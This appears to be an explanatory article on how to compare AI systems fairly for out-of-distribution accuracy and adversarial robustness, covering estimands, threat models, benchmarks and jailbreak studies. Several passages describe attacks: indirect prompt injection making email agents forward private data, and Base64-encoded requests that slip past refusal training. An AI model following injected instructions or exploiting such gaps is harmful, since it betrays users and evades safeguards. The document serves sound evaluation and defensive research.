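# How to compare AI systems fairly on out-of-distribution generalisation and adversarial robustness

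## What the two kinds of robustness are and why comparing them is hard

A machine learning system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. Researchers study two kinds of robustness. A system generalises out of distribution (OOD) if it still works on data from a source unlike its training data, such as scans from another hospital or questions in another language. It is adversarially robust if it still works when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers test for both in image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes; language models, which produce text; and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

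Researchers have published many scores for both kinds of robustness, but most cannot be compared directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes results on defences against attack as "routinely incomparable" because the papers reporting them do not share assumptions or methods. Part of the difficulty comes from the concepts themselves.

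### Training data, test data and shift

A classifier learns from pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. Statisticians treat these pairs as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), which sets how often each combination occurs. Test pairs from the same source, collected in the same way, are in-distribution (ID). Pairs from a source with a different distribution, q(x, y), are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between p and q is called a distribution shift.

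The joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and answers y can be written as p(x) p(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of answers given each input, or as p(y) p(x | y), the distribution of answers times the distribution of inputs given each answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes. The formulas below follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), and the examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

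| Kind of shift | What changes | From training to test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | Photographs of cats and dogs in training, cartoons of them in the test |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) \to q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | A disease spreads, while its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | The everyday name for a soft drink changes from one US region to the next |

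There is also sub-population shift, in which the same groups appear in different proportions, as when a speech recogniser trained mostly on young speakers is used in a care home.

Real shifts are messier than those in the table. The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would have been useless as a test for the disease, because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking. Such differences create spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. An ID test would not have exposed the problem, because its data would have had the same flaw.

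No system can cope with every shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nothing in the inputs would reveal the change, so no classifier could adjust to it from the inputs alone. The claim that a model generalises out of distribution is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the shift.

It is also incomplete because data is only OOD relative to a particular system's training. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unfamiliar fields of knowledge, unusual styles and mixtures of languages as typical OOD inputs for language models, but what is unfamiliar to one model may be common in another's training data. GLUE-X, a benchmark built on GLUE (a well-known set of English language-understanding tasks), was designed for models that train on one dataset and are tested on another. *On the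 Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) could not use GLUE-X because ChatGPT's training data may have contained all of GLUE.

Sources define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a summary of work by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory that classes tumour images from another hospital's scanner as "near-distribution". The summary reserves "out-of-distribution" for cases such as a type of tumour absent from training, where the model should flag the image rather than guess. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of image classifiers, uses OOD for the first situation, where the classes are familiar but the inputs have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with a brand-new class, which goes beyond the formula in the table.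 An "OOD score" may therefore be either an accuracy or the rate at which a model flags inputs. Below, OOD refers broadly to data from any source that differs from the training data, and the score is accuracy unless the text names another measure.

### An average and a worst case

Write h for the system and h(x) for its answer to x. The expression **1**[h(x) = y] equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. OOD accuracy is then

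$$A_q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\big].$$

OOD accuracy, A_q(h), is the average score over many items drawn from the new distribution, q, where a correct prediction scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. ID accuracy, A_p(h), is the same average for items drawn from p.

For adversarial robustness one also needs a set Δ of changes that the attacker may make. Robust accuracy is

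$$R_\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)=y]\Big].$$

The outer part is still an average over items. The worst case sits inside, in the minimum: an item earns its 1 only if the system answers correctly under every permitted change δ, and a single bad δ costs the whole item, however rare it is. (Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write both quantities as errors, so their attacker maximises where this one minimises.)

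The two readings can be far apart even when both are correct. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images, each with 1,000 permitted alterations, and it misclassifies each image under exactly one of them. Testing with randomly chosen alterations will give an accuracy of about 99.9%, while an attacker who can always find the bad alteration will measure 0%. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that real classifiers are somewhat like this, with most adversarial failures coming from small regions of the input space. They propose an intermediate measure, which counts an item as wrong only if more than a share ρ of the alterations fool the system. With ρ at 1%, the classifier in this example scores 100%, because only 0.1% of the alterations to each image fool it.

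If Δ includes leaving the input unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed ID accuracy, so R_Δ(h) ≤ A_p(h). No such inequality relates R_Δ(h) to OOD accuracy, A_q(h). Δ usually allows only tiny changes to each ID item, and a cartoon cat differs from a photographed cat by much more than that. A model can therefore withstand every permitted change to the photographs and still fail on cartoons, or do well on cartoons on average even though a tiny change to any photograph could make it fail.

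OOD accuracy and robust accuracy are also subject to different measurement errors. Testers estimate OOD accuracy from a sample of items, so the estimate may be too high or too low. Robust accuracy has a further problem, because nobody can try every δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, that calculating it exactly is intractable in general. Testers instead run attacks and report the share of items the system still gets right. That share is an upper bound on the true value for those items, and a weak attack can make the system look more robust than it is. Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the attacks came about equally close to the worst case for both systems, which is much harder to establish than whether both were tested on the same images.

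### How often the two scores part company

Li and colleagues give the clearest contrast. They tested two models that learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was trained to withstand corruptions such as blur and fog, while the other went through adversarial training, in which a model learns from training images that an attack has altered.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robust accuracy |
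|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against corruptions | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% |
| Trained against attacks | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% |

The first model scores 7.5 points higher on new data but only 1% under attack. The OOD average favours it slightly, because half of that average comes from corruptions, which the model was trained to withstand.

Robust accuracy is just as specific to the Δ used to measure it. The second model's 70.76% is its accuracy against the type of attack used in its training. When Li and colleagues tested the same model on six other types, its average accuracy fell to 35.80%.

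The two properties can still be related. Croce and colleagues found that, among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on their leaderboard, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. These models often had higher ordinary accuracy as well, so the link may partly reflect models that are better at everything. Effective robustness, which measures OOD accuracy against what ID accuracy would predict, is one way to separate robustness to shift from general accuracy. The Stanford group in CSET's summary evaluated more than 500 vision models on three tasks and five measures of reliability, including adversarial robustness. Almost every change to training improved one measure and left the others roughly unchanged. The main exception was pre-training, or starting from a model that has already learned a loosely related task, which improved the measures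 together but slightly reduced ID accuracy.

For language models the evidence is thinner. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tested methods designed for one kind of robustness on the other and found that little carried over. The correlation between the two kinds was near zero for LLaMA2-7b, negative for the larger LLaMA2-13b and positive for Mixtral. Three models, all old by now, can't support a rule about size or design, but they are enough to show that one score can't safely stand in for the other.

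### What attackers do

Most attacks on image classifiers change pixels by amounts too small to alter what a person sees. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues commonly let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, so that the agent follows them.

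Vassilev and colleagues call this last attack *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions. Here the attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

The formula for robust accuracy carries over to these attacks only loosely. An attacker may write anything, so a prompt has no natural small neighbourhood, and often there is no single right answer y, so somebody has to judge whether the attack succeeded. Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of the attacker's goals judged to have been reached, and they cap the number of attempts because they cannot compute a minimum over all possible texts. They also cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its general ability. *Security Challenges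 in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked 22 leading models of the time in 44 realistic scenarios, and the successful attacks carried over to other models regardless of size or capability.

Some jailbreaks work by exploiting a distribution shift. Vassilev and colleagues describe requests written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A model's training may have included enough Base64 for it to read the request, but none in the part that taught it to refuse. The same kind of input can therefore test either kind of robustness, depending on how it is chosen. Performance on foggy photographs should be averaged if a tester adds the fog by a fixed recipe, but treated as a worst case if an attacker picks the fog to suit each photograph.

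### Comparing methods and comparing systems

"Is A more robust than B?" can mean two things. A researcher may want to know whether one training method produces more robust models than another. A hospital choosing between two products wants to know which finished system will fail less often, and the reason for the difference doesn't matter much to it.

*ModelDiff* (2022) defines a learning algorithm as a map from training datasets to models. In these terms, a method is the map and a system is one of its outputs. To compare two methods, a researcher has to use the same data, network and amount of computation for both, and run each several times, since a single run may do well by chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the sampling of data, the random starting values of a network and the choice of training settings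 all affect results markedly. Strong evidence would ideally come from many trials that vary all of these, but they concede that this takes too much computation to be practical.

Most of those controls are irrelevant when comparing finished systems. If one vendor trained on ten times as much data, the effect of that data is part of what the buyer gets, and equalising it would mean testing a product that nobody sells. A fair comparison instead controls the test conditions. It gives both systems the same items, tools and settings, uses attacks of equal strength, and provides some assurance that neither system saw the answers in training.

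Leaderboards rank systems, but people read them as rankings of methods. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, one adversarial training method ranks first with a robust accuracy of 70.76%. With a smaller network, the same method scores 67.34% and ranks fourth, behind two rival methods. This is why Croce and colleagues list the network design beside each entry and mark the entries that used extra training data.

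### The choices behind every comparison

Suppose two developers each announce that prompt injection succeeds against their email agent 5% of the time. Each figure depends on seven choices. The example below is invented but typical of what the two developers might choose.

| Choice | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model resists injection | The product, filters included, resists injection |
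| Test data | 200 emails written for the test | 1,000 emails from real inboxes |
| Conditions | The agent can only read mail | The agent can read, send and delete mail |
| Attacks | A published list of injections | Specialists who write new injections against this agent |
| Attempts | One per goal | Up to 50 per goal |
| Scoring | Success means the agent completes the attacker's goal | Success means the agent takes any step towards it |
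| Statistics | One run, no margin of error | Five runs, with a 95% interval |

The claim comes first because it determines the estimand, the quantity one wants to know, and the other six choices should follow from it. On most rows the second developer set the harder test, so the second agent may well be safer, though this may be because of its filters rather than its model. No calculation on the two published figures can settle that, so someone would have to test both agents again under the same set of choices.

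## Stating exactly what is being compared

The two email agents had the same attack success rate, but their developers had measured different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Their answer draws on medical statistics and social science, and most of it applies to OOD accuracy too.

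### Estimands and estimates

They start with an imaginary clinical trial. Doctors assign patients at random to a new treatment or the standard one, and three years later 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. Claiming that the new treatment would also keep more future patients alive requires an inference. Calling the treatment "superior" also requires assuming that three-year survival outweighs side effects, cost and access.

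The estimand is the quantity being inferred, here the three-year survival rate among all such patients under a given treatment, and the 65% is an estimate of it. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, advises companies to define their estimands before a trial begins. A definition specifies the treatments, the population, the variable to record for each patient, the summary across patients, and how to handle events that complicate the result, such as a patient giving up the drug. A trial can count a patient who stops because of side effects as a failure, or it can use that patient's later measurements regardless, but it estimates a different quantity in each case. Testers of AI agents face a similar choice when an agent crashes halfway through a task.

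Suppose the researchers had compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. In any group, at least as many patients survive two years as three, so the comparison would favour the new treatment whatever its effect. A larger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues found an equivalent problem in a published comparison of jailbreaks, where one method needed only one success among 392 responses and the other was given a single response.

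### From an idea to a score

"Robust" begins as what social scientists call a background concept, a loose collection of meanings about which people may disagree. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Researchers first make the concept precise (systematisation), then turn the definition into a test (operationalisation), and then run the test. For an email agent, the four levels might look like this:

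| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | The agent resists prompt injection |
| Precise definition | The probability that an outsider who may send ten emails gets the agent to forward a private message |
| Test | 300 attack goals, a program that writes the emails, and a rule that searches outgoing mail for the private text |
| Score | 5% |

Something can go wrong at each step. In an example from *Position*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), one could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the definition would be useless. They therefore separate conceptual debates, about what a term should mean, from operational debates, about how to measure it. People with no technical training can contribute to the conceptual debates.

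Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the two estimands would bear on the claim. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each score measure its estimand. A comparison that fails the first condition can't support the claim, as with the survival rates. Some failures of the second do less harm. For instance, if a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both systems, and is still more likely to flag a real success than a failure, the systems will tend to be ranked correctly, though the measured gap between them will be wrong.

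Running the same test on both systems guarantees neither condition. A benchmark that was valid for last year's model may be invalid for this year's because the developer has since trained on its questions. Identical tests aren't always necessary either. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, researchers need one definition of toxicity but different test material for each language.

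Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, show that a test can fail badly even when the estimand is clear. They compared how well two models predict house prices across 20,640 districts of California. A decision tree had a typical error of about $74,000 and a linear model about $200,000, so the tree was clearly better. They then drew 2,000 districts at random, trained both models on them, and compared the models by cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Over 50,000 repetitions, this method picked the worse model 75.3% of the time.

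The cause was a few unusual districts where the linear model predicted prices of *minus* several million dollars. These errors dominated its true average error, but a sample of 2,000 often contained none of those districts. Averaged over all repetitions, the cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right, but a single run could still mislead. Binette and Reiter call such an outcome a rank reversal. They suggest making sure the sample includes the unusual districts, or reporting separate results for cities, suburbs and countryside.

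### The probabilistic threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, may change and may spend. Chouldechova and colleagues make it probabilistic by adding a distribution over the attacker's goals, without which a success rate has no population to refer to. Their version has three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion, s, is 1 if response R is the undesirable behaviour that the attacker sought with request P, and 0 otherwise. If the behaviour is a breach of company policy, s might be the verdict of an expert on that policy. Testers can rarely consult such an expert on every response, so they use a judge, often another language model. The claim is still about s, so a judge is useful only to the extent that it agrees with s.

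The goal distribution, 𝒟, specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets. Testers approximate it with a finite list of requests. The right distribution depends on the claim being tested. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If the company samples conversations in which testers were trying to provoke stereotypes, it will greatly overestimate the rate. Those conversations might suit a claim about what a determined attacker can achieve.

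Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially prone to this problem. A model may appear weaker on adult content than on crime simply because the test's adult-content requests were written in a way that gets past safeguards more easily. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests reflect what users ask. It then shows which harm occurs more often in use, but not which safeguard is weaker in absolute terms.

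The conditions, 𝒞, cover everything else that affects the attack: access to the system, the number of attempts, the system's settings, the attack's own settings, and whether the attacker developed the attack on this system or on another one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that success rates vary substantially with the attack's settings, while many papers report only a few of them. The scoring procedure matters as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom by changing how attacks were scored.

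With all three parts in place, the estimand for a single attempt is the attack success probability

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R;P) = 1\big],$$

where R is the system's response to an attack with goal P under conditions 𝒞. If the attacker has several attacks to choose from, written τ, one more decision is necessary:

$$\alpha_{\text{any}} = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\tau} s(R_\tau;P) = 1\Big], \qquad \alpha_{\text{best}} = \max_{\tau}\Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R_\tau;P) = 1\big].$$

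Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for two different quantities. The first is the share of goals on which at least one of the attacks works. The second is the success rate of the single attack that works on the most goals. If two jailbreaks each work on a different half of the goals, the first quantity is 100% and the second is 50%, for the same system and the same attacks.

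### Harmful requests that are not harmful

A set of requests has content validity if it represents the behaviour the test is supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the content validity of the requests in a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight language models. Chu and colleagues had written 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. As a baseline, they also sent the requests without a jailbreak. Between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of these plain requests counted as successful attacks, and in some categories the figure reached 80 to 94%.

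Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. The adult-content category, among those with very high baselines, included requests for tips on using dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one request, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to do something without doing it. Others left out the word "political", and Llama 3 answered one of them as a question about a marketing campaign.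 The policy was also ambiguous, because it prohibited users from "facilitating" political campaigning, which may or may not include giving general advice.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and contrasted them with OpenAI's explicit ban. The review undermines that conclusion, but it does not establish how many of the 160 requests are faulty, because the reviewers graded only ten in detail and relied on their own reading of the policy.

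Faulty requests can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose 40 of the 100 requests in a test are harmless, and the judge counts every helpful answer as a successful attack. A system that refuses everything scores 0%. A system that refuses the 60 harmful requests and answers the rest scores 40%, although it made no mistakes and is more useful.

### The same specification for new data

A claim about OOD accuracy needs the same care, although there is no attacker to describe. Binette and Reiter adapt the medical framework to machine learning in general: a definition of the estimand names the population, the way of obtaining and handling the data, the metric for each item and the method of aggregation. For OOD claims it is convenient to specify four things:

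- the task, including what counts as a right answer;
- the systems, and the sources from which each one learned;
- the target distribution, meaning the new source of data and the share of each group within it;
- the metric, such as the mean, the score in the worst group or the drop from ID accuracy.

Which system does better can depend on the target distribution. Binette and Reiter compared two small language models on instructions to format text in a particular way. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B managed 80% and 45%. If a share *h* of the questions is hard, their overall success rates are 88 − 52*h* and 80 − 35*h* per cent. These are equal when *h* is 8/17, or about 47%. Llama has the higher success rate below that share and Mistral above it, so we can't say which model is better at formatting without knowing how hard the users' questions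 are.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, express this idea in general form. They divide data into domains, such as hospitals or regions, and treat both training and test data as mixtures of them. If a system's accuracy in domain *d* is $A_d$ and that domain makes up a share $w_d$ of the target, then

$$A_{\text{mean}} = \sum_d w_d A_d, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_d A_d.$$

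In one of their datasets, models identify land use from satellite images. A model scored 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. On a test set containing only these two regions, its mean score would be about 53% if 90% of the images were from the Americas, and about 44% if the images were evenly split. Its worst-region score would be 32.8% in both cases.

Koh and colleagues typically use mean performance when the test domains are entirely new, as when a model trained at some hospitals is used at another, and worst-group performance when the domains are familiar but their proportions change. This is a sensible default, but the choice should ultimately depend on the purpose of the comparison. A public service may care about its worst-served group whether or not that group appeared in the training data.

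*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a model trained for the best average may fail on unusual domains, while training for the worst domain tends to produce overly cautious models that guard against unlikely cases. As a compromise, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes measuring the level of error a model stays below in, say, 90% of domains. This resembles the earlier idea of ignoring a small share ρ of harmful alterations to an image, except that it ignores a share of domains. The quantile approach requires enough domains to estimate a percentile, and some reason to think that future domains will resemble them.

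The drop from ID to OOD accuracy needs the most caution. If one system falls from 92% to 80% and another from 74% to 70%, the second has the smaller drop but makes more mistakes on the OOD data. Calculating the drop also requires an ID score, which is hard to obtain for a commercial model whose developer doesn't disclose its training data.

### When a single failure is enough

Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, aims to show that some failure is possible or to find problems nobody had thought of, rather than to measure anything. One successful attack is enough for either purpose, so it would be odd to require a distribution of goals first. Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede quantitative tests.

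Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Their conditions apply when people use red teaming to produce success rates that others might compare. The concession barely weakens their argument, because existence proofs rarely support a comparison. If a team finds a way to break system B and none to break system A, A may be stronger, or the team may have spent a month on B and a week on A. An existence proof can settle an absolute claim. If a vendor promises that no email can make its agent delete files, one email that does so refutes the promise. But that email cannot show how often the agent would fail, or whether a competitor's agent would fail less often.

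### Two complete claims from one vague one

Suppose a housing association wants to buy an agent to handle its tenants' emails, and a consultant reports that "agent A is more robust than agent B". Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues suggest a one-line form for any such measurement: the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The consultant's sentence supplies a concept and nothing else. Filling in the rest produces two separate claims, as in this invented example:

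| Part | Test on new data | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Agents A and B as sold, filters included; neither vendor has trained on the association's emails | The same two products |
| Task or success criterion | The agent sends each email to the right one of 12 departments | The agent sends a tenant's personal data to an outside address |
| Population | Emails that tenants will write over the next year, in five languages | Attempts to obtain each of 40 kinds of personal data, equally weighted |
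| Conditions | Both agents get the same instructions and list of departments | The attacker can only send emails, adapts them to each agent and has 20 attempts per goal |
| Crashes | A crash counts as a wrong answer | A crash counts as a failed attempt |
| Summary | Accuracy in the agent's worst language | Share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once |
| Claim | A scores at least 3 points higher than B | A scores at least 5 points lower than B |

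Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for accuracy in language *g* and $\alpha^{(20)}$ for the probability that an attacker reaches a goal within 20 attempts. The two claims are then

$$\min_g \text{Acc}_g(A) - \min_g \text{Acc}_g(B) \ge 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha^{(20)}(B) - \alpha^{(20)}(A) \ge 0.05.$$

Either claim can be true while the other is false, and each depends on decisions that the association has to make for itself. It chose to judge each agent by its worst language because it has a duty to all its tenants. A company interested only in its total workload might use the mean across languages instead, and could then prefer the other agent. Weighting the 40 kinds of data equally means that a leaked phone number counts as much as a leaked bank statement, so the association may want to change the weights before testing begins.

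The rule for crashes shows why it helps to write both specifications together. An agent that crashes on every unusual email will look very secure under attack, because it never leaks anything. The test on new data counts those crashes as errors, provided its sample of benign emails includes enough unusual ones.

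## Building tests that lie outside every system's training data

The housing association's test on new data relied on neither vendor having trained on the association's emails. Even if neither had, the test may be easier for one agent than for the other. Suppose vendor A trained on 40,000 emails from tenants of other landlords, while vendor B trained only on office correspondence. Tenants' emails are then OOD for B but fairly ordinary for A. If A sorts 90% of them correctly and B sorts 80%, A may be better at handling unfamiliar data, or the data may have been less unfamiliar to A. The association can buy A either way, but anyone who claims that A generalises better has to rule out the second explanation.

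Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. It can contain test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. It can also contain none of the test items but many others with the same shift, such as foggy photographs from another source. Deleting duplicates from the training data removes the contamination but leaves these other examples of the shift.

Write $T_s$ for the training data of system *s*, and $d(x, T_s)$ for the distance from a test item *x* to the most similar thing in that data. The item is OOD for every system in the comparison if

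$$\min_s d(x, T_s) \ge c,$$

where *c* is the distance at which testers agree to call an item unfamiliar. One system with closer training data is enough to break the condition. Developers rarely publish $T_s$, however, and researchers have no agreed way to measure *d*, so testers mostly rely on indirect methods.

### How web data caught up with ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by corrupting its validation photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as compression artefacts, each at five strengths. Classifiers trained only on the clean photographs had to generalise to do well on ImageNet-C, and it became the standard out-of-distribution test for image classifiers.

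Many newer models learn from images collected from the web, which are often blurred or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. CLIP, a model that learned to match web images with their captions, does much better on the older OOD tests than models trained on ImageNet. This may be because it generalises better or because the test images differ less from its training data, and the scores alone can't show which.

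A model trained only on ImageNet may still have seen corruptions similar to those in the test. Developers often alter training images to make a model more robust. Li, Klein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some of these alterations helped on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C (ICML 2025) to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web data. They looked for distortions that would be rare even on the web and would test a useful ability, such as recognising an object from its overall shape when local detail is misleading. They chose six, each at five strengths, and applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". This gives 131,040 images, enough for a 3-point difference between two models to be statistically significant.

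For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to choose a class. They practised on other distortions first, so they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best result among the 18 models that the researchers report in detail. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best human | Average human |
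|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the image and its colours sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
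| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

A large model called EVA-G scored highest overall, at 67.5%. A ResNet-50, a much older design, scored 19.9%, although the two are only about 9 points apart on clean ImageNet photographs (89.8% and 81.2%). GPT-4o scored 54.1%.

Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best humans on OOD images. The table supports this for the last three distortions, but the models may not be recognising the objects. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models rely on what remains of the background. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the overall 55.2% in the "best human" row must combine the results of several people.

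To show that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is, the researchers offer three kinds of evidence. The first is their search for similar pictures. The second is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

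$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports ranking LAION-C as further out of distribution than ImageNet-C, but there is no FID threshold above which data count as out of distribution.

The third piece of evidence, that models find LAION-C harder, is weaker because a distortion can also be hard when it destroys the information needed to recognise the object. Some of the difficulty also comes from the design, because the researchers tuned the distortion strengths so that either humans or a mid-sized model fell to chance at the top level.

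To check whether the test images were still recognisable after distortion, researchers took a model pre-trained on LAION and trained it further on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so a model trained on the distortions can recognise most of the images. Accuracy on the Stickers distortion reached only 67%, which suggests that some of those images are close to unsolvable. Familiarity with the distortions added about 30 points to the model's average score, while its accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (99.8% before, 99.2% after). If two developers published these before and after scores for essentially the same model, a reader who didn't know about the extra training would conclude that one was far more robust.

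Models also rank differently on the old test and the new one. Among 40 models scoring at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li, Klein and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.66 between the two rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests, minus the share in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.66 means that about one pair in six changes order between the tests.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

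Synthetic distortions suit images better than text. For text, researchers can train on several datasets and test on one they left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. The classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to score how likely the prompt is to be malicious.

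He measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If *f* is the classifier's score, *x*⁺ a random malicious prompt and *x*⁻ a random benign one, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[f(x^+) > f(x^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[f(x^+) = f(x^-)].$$

AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold for blocking a prompt, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee high accuracy at any particular threshold.

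Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. He first cross-validated on the pooled data, so the classifier trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets. Classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the separate test sets that came with six of the datasets. He then merged two datasets, leaving 17, and tested on each one in turn after training on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly on unseen datasets, compared with about 0.3% on the separate test sets, a roughly 29-fold increase. With three other language models, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing was similar or larger, up to 16.5 points.

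The likely cause is that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, such as a collection of company emails. A classifier can label the emails correctly from their format, even if it has learned nothing about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

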